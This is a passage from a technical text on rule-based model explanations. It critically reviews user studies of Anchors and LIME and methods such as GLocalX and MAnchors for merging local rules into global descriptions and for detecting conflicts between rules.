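A rule can hold for other inputs and still lead readers to wrong predictions. In the uniform population, the lender's rule "if income is over 50 and debt is between 10 and 50, then approve" covers 20% of applicants and has no exceptions. The model also approves people with an income of at most 50 and a debt over 50, who make up a quarter of the population. A reader who took the rule to mean that the model refuses everyone the rule doesn't cover would be wrong about 31% of them.

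The simulated users in the 2018 test-set experiment never made this mistake, because they applied an anchor only where its conditions held. For real readers, Ribeiro and colleagues define "human precision" as the share of a person's confident predictions of the model's output that are correct.

### The 2018 study of anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the *adult* and *rcdv* datasets, each student looked at ten of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten random test inputs. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Each student got anchors for one dataset and LIME for the other. They also predicted how a visual question-answering model would answer 20 questions about each of two images, before and after seeing an explanation. The students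 were to answer only when very confident and otherwise choose "I don't know".

Each cell gives human precision first and then the share of inputs that students answered, both in percent:

| Explanations seen | *adult* | *rcdv* | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
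| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | | |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | | |

After one explanation, human precision ranged from 93.0% to 100% with anchors and from 57.5% to 98.1% with LIME. On the first image, students with a LIME explanation did worse than students with none. However, LIME matched anchors on *rcdv* after one explanation and was slightly ahead on *adult* after two.

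Students also worked faster with anchors, averaging 3.7 to 19.2 seconds per prediction, compared with 8.6 to 37.8 seconds with LIME. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

High precision is easier to reach when people answer less often. Multiplying precision by the share answered gives roughly how many of every 100 inputs the students got right, and the rest of their answers were wrong:

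| Task and number of explanations | LIME, right / wrong | Anchors, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *adult*, one | 61 / 28 | 43 / 0 |
| *adult*, two | 71 / 8 | 54 / 8 |
| *rcdv*, one | 54 / 1 | 24 / 1 |
| *rcdv*, two | 46 / 17 | 43 / 2 |
| First image, one | 41 / 30 | 30 / 2 |
| Second image, one | 41 / 13 | 27 / 0 |

Students gave more right answers with LIME in all six comparisons. With anchors they gave far fewer wrong answers in four of the comparisons and about the same number in the other two. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. A loan officer who can pass doubtful cases to a colleague would want anchors, while one who has to give every applicant an estimate might do better with LIME.

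### Answers beyond the rule

After seeing one anchor, students answered 43% of the *adult* inputs, although an average anchor on that dataset covers only 8 to 11% of the test set. On *rcdv* they answered 25%, while an average anchor covers 1 to 7%. If the anchors they saw were typical, most of their answers were for inputs that the anchor didn't cover.

The perfect precision on *adult* makes this hard to believe. If the anchor covered 11% of the inputs and the students answered another 32% from general knowledge, they should have made about 14 errors per 100 inputs, since they were right 55% of the time without explanations. They made none. The anchor they saw was probably much broader than average. One of the paper's examples for this dataset, "no capital gain or loss, never married", could well apply to many people. The anchor may also have taught the students something about people it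 didn't cover, such as that marital status affects the model's predictions.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 8 to 11% is an average over the anchors for all validation instances and three models, while each student saw only one or two anchors, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain how they chose those anchors. The students had also already seen ten predictions, and had answered 80% of the inputs before they saw any explanation. Seeing an anchor made them much more cautious, though they still answered some inputs it didn't cover.

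The second anchor gives some reason to think they did. It raised the share of *adult* inputs answered from 43% to 62%, but precision fell to 87%. If the first anchor's results had carried over unchanged, only about 59% of the additional answers would have been right, hardly better than with no explanation. This calculation is rough because each round used new inputs.

The study was also small. The 26 students were divided between two methods, so about 13 used anchors on each dataset and made about 130 predictions per round. For *adult* after one anchor, 56 of these were actual answers. The answers weren't independent, because each student applied the same rule to all ten inputs. If they had been, 56 right answers would support a human precision of at least 95%. With the second explanation, LIME's precision rose by 22 points on *adult* and fell by 25 on *rcdv*, so the results seem to have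 depended a lot on which explanations the students happened to see.

### Requiring an answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that this design favours very narrow explanations by allowing "I don't know", and that a student can often match an accurate model by guessing the true label. They therefore required an answer for every input and chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on about half of them.

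Their participants were 32 undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics. The black boxes were neural networks, one for *adult* and one that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each person used one of five explanation methods, including Anchors and LIME, and took two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same inputs again, without being able to look back at the examples.
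- In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They then did this again with an explanation of the original output in front of them.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows and the last two divide the same answers in different ways:

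| Answers | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| *adult* | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Forward test | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 9.1 |
| Counterfactual test | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |

None of the estimated effects of anchors on accuracy is clearly different from zero, but the intervals are wide enough to include a useful improvement. On *adult*, the interval runs from a 4-point drop in accuracy to a 14-point gain.

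Of the ten combinations of method and dataset, only LIME on *adult* produced a significant gain (p = 0.014). If no method had any effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one p value that low would be about 13%. The experiment also doesn't show that LIME is better than Anchors, since the difference between them on *adult* is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

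Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, although seeing the same examples and test inputs a second time may also have helped participants. Having another group repeat the test without explanations would have measured the effect of repetition.

Requiring answers would have removed the advantage of anchors over LIME in the 2018 study too. If those students had tossed a coin whenever they chose "I don't know", they would have been right 69% of the time with anchors, 72% with LIME and 62% with no explanation, averaged over both tabular datasets and both rounds. So the two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. Anchors helped people recognise when they could predict the model, but a test that requires an answer every time doesn't measure this.

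The counterfactual test is especially difficult with anchors. In one case, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, so the anchor no longer applied. The model labelled the new sentence negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct after participants saw the explanation.

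The network for *adult* classified about 83% of the test set correctly, so balancing the inputs also made its errors three times as common in the experiment as in ordinary use. An anchor with 95% precision on the ordinary mix may be less precise on the balanced inputs, and participants who applied it correctly would then have scored lower.

### Naming the reason and predicting the output

The students in both of those experiments had some technical training. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 45 lay people each, which compared rules with examples of similar past cases and with no explanation. A fictitious system advised people with diabetes to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. The researchers wrote its rules by hand, so the explanations were always true of the system. For example, it advised a lower dose for anyone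 planning to drink more than one unit of alcohol.

In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice. They then saw 30 new situations without explanations, predicted the system's advice in each, and chose which of three listed factors had decided it. The group with rules identified the deciding factor significantly more often than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice itself (p = 0.264).

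The effect size printed for prediction can't be right. The paper gives the same figures for both measures, an F value of 14.816 with explanation style accounting for 41% of the variance, but with 45 people in three groups, prediction's p value of 0.264 corresponds to an F of about 1.4 and 6% of the variance. An effect of that size could be real, and 15 people per group are too few to detect it reliably. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that such rules "are not sufficient to predict system behavior", but a non-significant result can't show that. They also suspect the advice was too intuitive, since people without explanations already picked the deciding factor almost 70% of the time.

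Participants with rules also reported a better understanding of the system than those without explanations did (p = 0.001). Across all participants, reported understanding had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007). Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. For *adult*, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. The students' preference for anchors in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that anchors helped them.

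In the second insulin experiment, participants had to choose the right dose while seeing the advice and any explanation for it, and the advice was wrong a third of the time. Participants given rules followed the advice more often than those given no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The difference in how often they followed the advice was barely significant (p = 0.049), and this result excludes one participant in the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time.

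In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2023) ran a larger study that tested only whether people understood the model's reasons. He recruited 280 crowdworkers to judge people's risk of obesity or of reoffending. Most saw rules, feature weights or counterfactual examples, as text or as graphics, and a control group saw no explanation. He measured understanding by whether the features that users considered important matched those in the explanation, and he judged rules the most effective format. Each group had 20 people per domain, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 0.6 standard deviations.

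This result fits the first insulin experiment, where rules helped people name the deciding factor. But a reader can know that income and debt matter to the lender and still predict the wrong outcome. Readers can also mistake sufficient conditions for necessary ones. Delaunay's slides describe rule-based methods such as Anchors as computing "necessary conditions", though an anchor's conditions are only sufficient.

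### Testing readers on one's own model

An analyst should recruit participants similar to the people who will use the rules, because students who know what a conditional probability is may apply the rules more carefully than customers or caseworkers. One group gets the rules, another gets linear explanations of the same instances, and a third sees the same examples without explanations. If the first two groups repeat a test, the third should too. The explanation should stay on the screen if users will have it in front of them in practice, since hiding it also tests participants' memory.

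The test inputs should not include the explained instances. If the rule's coverage is low, the analyst can draw half of the inputs from inside the rule and half from outside. If the rule's coverage in the target population is $c$, and participants are right about a share $a_{\text{in}}$ of the inputs inside it and $a_{\text{out}}$ of those outside, their accuracy for the population is

$$a=c\,a_{\text{in}}+(1-c)\,a_{\text{out}}$$

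For a rule that covers 20% of applicants, 98% accuracy inside and 60% outside give 68%, while the unweighted average would suggest 79%.

For each input, participants should give their best guess of the model's output and then say whether they would rely on that guess. The same experiment would then measure accuracy from all the guesses, as Hase and Bansal did, and human precision and perceived coverage from the guesses participants would rely on.

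The analyst should then sort each wrong answer into one of three groups. If the input satisfies the rule and the participant followed it, the rule was wrong. If the input satisfies the rule but the participant gave a different output, they misapplied it. If the input doesn't satisfy the rule, the participant had to guess, and a confident wrong answer suggests that they thought the rule told them more than it did. A more precise rule would fix only the first kind of error. For the others, the analyst could add "this rule gives no information about anyone else" to the explanation and test the new version.

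The sample needs to be larger than in most of these studies. Hase and Bansal had about four people per combination of method and dataset, and their 215 answers for anchors on *adult* gave a margin of error of 8.6 points. They would have needed about 1,300 answers, six times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points. The extra answers should come from new participants and new inputs, because more answers from the same four people would mostly measure those four people more precisely.

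## Combining rules from many instances into a description of the model

A local rule covers few inputs, and readers tend to guess about the rest. If rules transfer, an analyst can compute them for many instances and show the reader a set that covers much more of the model's behaviour. For the second invented lender, five rules settle every application in the uniform population:

| Rule | Coverage | Coverage it adds |
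|---|---|---|
| Income over 50, debt over 50: refuse | 25% | 25% |
| Income at most 50, debt over 50: approve | 25% | 25% |
| Income at most 50, debt at most 50: refuse | 25% | 25% |
| Income over 50, debt 10 to 50: approve | 20% | 20% |
| Debt under 10: refuse | 10% | 5% |

### Selecting anchors that cover different inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues choose $K$ anchors that together cover as many validation instances as possible. Checking every set of $K$ anchors would take too long, so they use a greedy method that first picks the anchor that covers the most instances, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most instances not yet covered. The last column of the table shows this for the lender. "Debt under 10" covers 10% of applicants but adds only 5%, because an earlier rule already covers the other half of those applicants.

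Coverage is submodular, meaning the gain from adding a given rule never increases as the set grows. The greedy method therefore reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of rules.

On the recidivism data, with boosted trees as the black box, one random anchor covered 4.8% of the test set on average, while ten selected anchors covered about 50%. Most of this difference comes from having ten rules instead of one, since ten random anchors would cover up to 48% on average, depending on how much they overlapped. Selection helps by avoiding overlap and favouring broad rules. When explanations were selected, anchors also covered more than LIME at equal precision, although neither method was clearly better when explanations were picked at random.

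Ten rules still leave half of the inputs uncovered, and these may include every input with a particular output. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for many models, using a fixed number of rules $K$ left a class without any rule. An analyst can avoid this by adding rules until coverage stops rising, or by selecting rules for each output separately.

A set of rules can also be less precise than each rule in it. Suppose two approval rules each cover 100 applicants and are wrong about five. They have 90 applicants in common, and both are right about all 90. Together the rules cover 110 applicants and are wrong about ten, so the set's precision is about 91%, although each rule's precision is 95%. The analyst should therefore measure the precision of the whole set on new inputs.

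Computing the candidates can take much longer than selecting from them. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) consider it infeasible to process every word of every document in a short analysis session. They look only for the words with the most influence across the dataset, and some of their shortcuts are faster but less accurate.

### How GLocalX merges rules

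Selection leaves each rule as the search produced it. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, rewrite local rules into more general ones. They assume that similar instances have similar explanations, and that similar explanations can combine into slightly more general ones. Their method starts with one LORE rule per instance and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort all pairs of rules by the Jaccard similarity of the sets of records they cover.
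2. Draw a batch of 128 records and merge the most similar pair on it. If the rules have the same output, join them into a broader rule. If they have different outputs, cut one back so that they no longer overlap.
3. Keep the merged version if it balances fidelity and complexity at least as well as the original pair. Otherwise, try the next pair.
4. Repeat until no merge passes, then discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

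After the first round, the method merges sets of rules in the same way.

For step 3, Setzu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. Its standard form is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln\hat L$$

where $k$ measures complexity, $n$ is the number of records, and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the data under the model. They use the average rule length for $k$ and fidelity for the log-likelihood $\ln\hat L$. Taken literally, this would give fidelity almost no weight. With 128 records, one condition more or less changes the score by 4.85, while a fall in fidelity from 100% to 0% changes it by only 2. The software presumably scales the terms differently, and an analyst who reimplements the method has to choose the scale.

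### A merge worked by hand

Take two local rules for the lender:

- If income is over 50 and debt is at most 50, then approve.
- If debt is under 10, then refuse.

In the uniform population, the approval rule covers 25% of applicants with a precision of 80%, and the refusal rule covers 10% with a precision of 100%. Both cover the 5% with an income over 50 and a debt under 10. Together they cover 30%, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/30, or 0.17.

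Because the two rules have different outputs, GLocalX performs a cut, which keeps the rule with the higher fidelity, here the refusal rule, and subtracts its range from the other rule. The approval rule covered debts of at most 50 and the refusal rule covers debts under 10, so the approval rule is left with debts from 10 to 50. Its income condition stays because the refusal rule doesn't mention income. The approval rule becomes "if income is over 50 and debt is between 10 and 50, then approve", which covers 20% of applicants without exceptions. The merge corrects an error that could not be found by sampling only the approval rule's own neighbourhood.

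One approval rule requires an income of 50 to 65 and a debt of 35 to 50, and another requires an income of 60 to 90 and a debt of 20 to 40. Joining them combines their ranges for each feature, which gives an income of 50 to 90 and a debt of 20 to 50. The original rules together cover 8% of applicants. The joined rule covers 12%, and the lender's model approves all of the additional 4%.

Both operations can go wrong. A join drops every condition that only one of the rules contains. In a neighbourhood where all debts lie between 20 and 45, a tree might produce "if income is over 50, then approve". Joining this with the correct rule for debts of 10 to 50 would remove the debt condition, and the joined rule would be right for only 40% of the applicants it covers. The check in step 3 has to catch such cases.

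A cut can remove too much because it subtracts ranges one feature at a time. Suppose the refusal rule applied only to applicants with an income over 70 and a debt under 10. Removing only the overlap from the original approval rule would leave it covering 22% of applicants. GLocalX would cut both ranges, leaving only incomes of 50 to 70 and debts of 10 to 50, which cover 8% of applicants. The example of a cut in Setzu's slides, *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*, involves only age, so the problem doesn't arise.

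### What the merged rules achieved

Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on *adult*, *compas*, *german* and *diva*, a private tax-fraud dataset from the Italian Ministry of Economics. They used random forests as black boxes on all four datasets, and also neural networks and SVMs on *adult* and *compas*. They measured fidelity on held-out real records, so their figures are more informative than LORE's scores on its own neighbours.

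For comparison, they trained global models on the black box's outputs. These were a full decision tree, a tree with at most four levels, and CPAR, which learns a list of rules directly from data. They also tried using all the local rules together without merging them. If several rules with different outputs cover a record, GLocalX uses the most accurate one, and if none does, it returns the majority output. Setzu gives these averages:

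| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 85.1% | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| GLocalX without real data | 83.5% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| CPAR | 86.6% | 91.6 | 3.1 |
| Full decision tree | 87.5% | 1,036.5 | 6.6 |
| Tree with at most four levels | 85.5% | 29.1 | 2.6 |
| All local rules | 76.8% | 2,660.2 | 4.1 |

GLocalX came within 2.4 points of the full tree with less than 1% as many rules. The small tree had slightly higher fidelity than GLocalX and shorter rules, and the count of 29 may overstate its size. A tree with four levels of two-way splits has at most 16 leaves, and therefore at most 16 rules. On *compas*, the count was 30 for all three black boxes, which is the number of nodes below the root in a full tree of that depth. If the figure counts nodes, GLocalX's advantage in size is much smaller than it appears in the table. A small tree is the better first choice for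 someone who has the data and can query the model.

The results only partly support the assumption behind GLocalX. On *compas*, using all the local rules together without merging gave a fidelity of only 63% to 70%, compared with 76% to 87% after merging. Fidelity before merging would have been higher if the local rules had held for the whole model. On *adult*, merging added no more than about three percentage points. The local rules therefore contained useful information about other inputs, but many gave wrong predictions for them.

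GLocalX also discards the rules with the lowest fidelity, so it is unclear how much the merging contributed. Applying the same filter to the unmerged rules would have separated the two effects. Some of the fidelity may also come from defaulting to the majority output. When Setzu tightened the filter so that the average number of rules fell from 31 to fewer than four, fidelity rose slightly, from 83% to 84%. Either a few good rules or a default answer that usually matches the model's output might explain this.

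Another experiment better supports the idea that similar instances share explanations. Setzu and colleagues gave GLocalX random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the local rules, and fidelity changed little. Most of the local rules were apparently redundant, so an analyst could start with a small sample of instances and add more only if fidelity improves.

Some methods build a global description without merging rules. Müller and colleagues find groups of features that are often important together in local explanations, and draw boxes around the training examples in those features. Each box is the smallest that contains its examples, so unlike a join, it never extends beyond the range of observed inputs. They then greedily select a small set of boxes for each output. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) instead reduce a large collection of simple local models, and report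 that as few as five can imitate the black box on many problems.

### Starting from an earlier rule

An analyst who needs explanations for thousands of inputs can also use rules from earlier searches to find new ones faster. *MAnchors* describes a method that stores an unfinished rule from each full Anchors search, with a precision of at least 80% but below 95%. These rules are short and broad, so they are more likely to be useful for other inputs.

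When a new input arrives, the method looks for the most similar stored input. If none is similar enough, it runs the ordinary Anchors search and stores the unfinished rule. If it finds a match, it adapts the stored rule in two steps:

- The horizontal transformation replaces each condition with the most similar feature of the new input. For the review "This is the best movie that I've ever seen", the rule is the word "best". For "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", the corresponding word is "nice". A small number of samples then serves to remove conditions that contribute little.
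- The vertical transformation continues the Anchors search from this rule instead of the empty one, adding conditions until the rule passes the precision test.

The time saved depends on the black box:

| Black box and task | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, incomes | 2.11 times | 54% |
| Neural network, incomes | 1.87 times | 51% |
| Boosted trees, incomes | 1.76 times | 46% |
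| Random forest, film reviews | 1.69 times | 32% |
| Llama 3 (8B), film reviews | 8.74 times | 87% |
| YOLOv8, images | 1.92 times | 47% |

For Llama 3, the average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds. Explanations for Gemma 2 (2B), a smaller language model, sped up less, by factors of 4.56 and 2.91 on two other text datasets.

Precision was nearly the same as with the original search, because the adapted rule has to pass the same test. For Llama 3, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. The extra condition probably comes from imperfect matches, where the search starts with a word that doesn't help and has to add another that does. On one of Gemma's datasets, coverage fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13.

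The experiments tested rules leniently, setting the error probability $\delta$ to 0.6, compared with 0.05 in the original Anchors paper. By the definition in *MAnchors*, a rule then needs only a 40% probability of reaching the threshold. Both methods used this value, so the comparison of their speeds is fair, but reliable rules would require a lower $\delta$ and probably longer searches.

MAnchors starts from a neighbour's rule when explaining a new input, which works better than starting from an empty rule. This supports the idea that similar inputs have related explanations. MAnchors also tests the resulting rule on the new input, which GLocalX does not do for each instance, but it does not produce a global description of the model.

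### Global rules from exact explanations

Combining rules that have exceptions may lead to errors, so an analyst could start from explanations that have none. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for the simple graph convolution, a type of model that classifies the nodes of a network. For example, it can classify scientific papers linked by citations, using the words in each paper and in papers up to two links away.

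An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the output, whatever the values of the others. Checking this is usually hard, but here each class's score is a weighted sum. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount that word $i$, in a particular paper, adds to the predicted class's lead over a rival. A set $S$ of such words is sufficient if the lead survives the worst case for all the others:

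$$\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\min(0,\delta_i)\ \ge\ 0$$

Suppose four words contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2. Fixing only the first is enough, because the worst case is 5 − 2 = 3. To find a minimal set, the algorithm starts with all the words and tries to remove each in turn. The result depends on the order of removal, because fixing only the second word is also enough, with a worst case of 3 − 2 = 1.

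These explanations name particular papers, so they don't apply elsewhere. Cavalcante and Rocha replace each paper with its distance, which gives conditions such as "a paper one link away contributes this word to the explanation". They then train a decision tree on these conditions and the model's outputs, and read the global rules from its paths. They compared the results with LogicXGNN, an earlier method that extracts rules from graph networks:

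| Dataset | Fidelity, new method | Rules | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The ten broadest rules covered 80% of the papers in Cora, 86% in Citeseer and 99% in PubMed. On a fourth, synthetic network, both methods had perfect fidelity, but LogicXGNN used four rules and the other method used six.

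Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't carry over to the global rules. Applying these rules to a new paper also requires running the model on it first, because their conditions refer to the paper's own explanation, which can't be computed without the model's output. That output affects which words enter the explanation, so the tree may recover the output from the explanation. A fidelity of 90.7% therefore doesn't mean that a reader could predict the model's output for nine papers in ten. The method also depends on the weighted sum, and Cavalcante and Rocha leave its extension to other graph networks to future work.

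### When two rules disagree

When several rules are used together, two rules with different outputs may cover the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare with anchors because each anchor has high precision and the greedy selection favours rules that overlap little.

The first reason puts a limit on the conflict between any two rules. Since one of two conflicting anchors $A$ and $B$ must be wrong, their overlap can't be larger than their errors combined. If both have a precision of at least $\tau$ on the same distribution,

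$$P(\text{both apply})\le(1-\tau)\big(\mathrm{cov}(A)+\mathrm{cov}(B)\big)$$

Two anchors, each with 95% precision and 4.8% coverage, can conflict on at most 0.48% of inputs. For ten such anchors, the limit is 2.4%. But with 1,000, an input satisfies 48 anchors on average, and 2.4 of those are wrong about it. Conflicts could then be common, and the second reason doesn't apply if the analyst keeps all the anchors instead of selecting a few.

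Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) report in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that Anchors does not prevent such conflicts, and they show how to find them without querying the black box. Two rules overlap if some possible input satisfies the conditions of both, and a logic solver can check this while taking known facts into account. In one of their examples, a rule for output 0 requires a weight under 85 and a size over 120. It can't conflict with a rule for output 1 that requires a weight over 90, but it does conflict with another that requires a weight over 80, a salary, the colour blue and any size except 140. A person with a salary, the colour blue, a weight of 82 and a size of 130 satisfies both.

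To find conflicts between rules made of ranges, the analyst only has to check whether the ranges overlap on every feature the rules share. Known facts can rule out some apparent conflicts. For example, a rule that requires a salary doesn't conflict with one that requires an age under 18 if no child in the population has a salary. With 500 approval rules and 500 refusal rules, there are 250,000 pairs to check, which is little work for a computer.

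When two rules conflict on a real input, a single query to the black box shows which rule is wrong. To repair the rules, the analyst can sample inputs from the overlap and query the black box on them. If nearly all the outputs match one rule, the other needs a further condition, as in the lender's cut. If the outputs are mixed, both rules need a further condition. Checking for conflicts won't find every bad rule, because two wrong rules that give the same output don't conflict.

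When rules conflict and the black box isn't available, a common solution is to follow the more accurate rule, as GLocalX does. The reader then needs to know each rule's accuracy. In one example from Setzu and colleagues, six rules describe a random forest on *compas*. One predicts no reoffending for men under 45 with at least four prior offences, and another predicts reoffending for anyone with a past time in prison below 8. Both rules cover a 30-year-old man with five prior offences and a past time in prison below 8, so the reader can't tell from the conditions alone which prediction to follow.

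Choosing rules by accuracy can also favour the wrong one. A rule that was correct for three out of three records has a higher accuracy than one that was correct for 97 out of 100. But the 95% lower confidence limit for precision is only 37% for the first rule, and about 92% for the second. Comparing these limits is safer than comparing the raw accuracies.

The alternative is to build rules that can't conflict. The paths of a single decision tree never conflict, because each input follows only one. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proves that no method for computing explanations from a dataset can explain every instance, leave out all unnecessary conditions and avoid all conflicts at once. Some methods explain every instance without conflicts, but some of their rules must have more conditions than they need to explain the instance alone.
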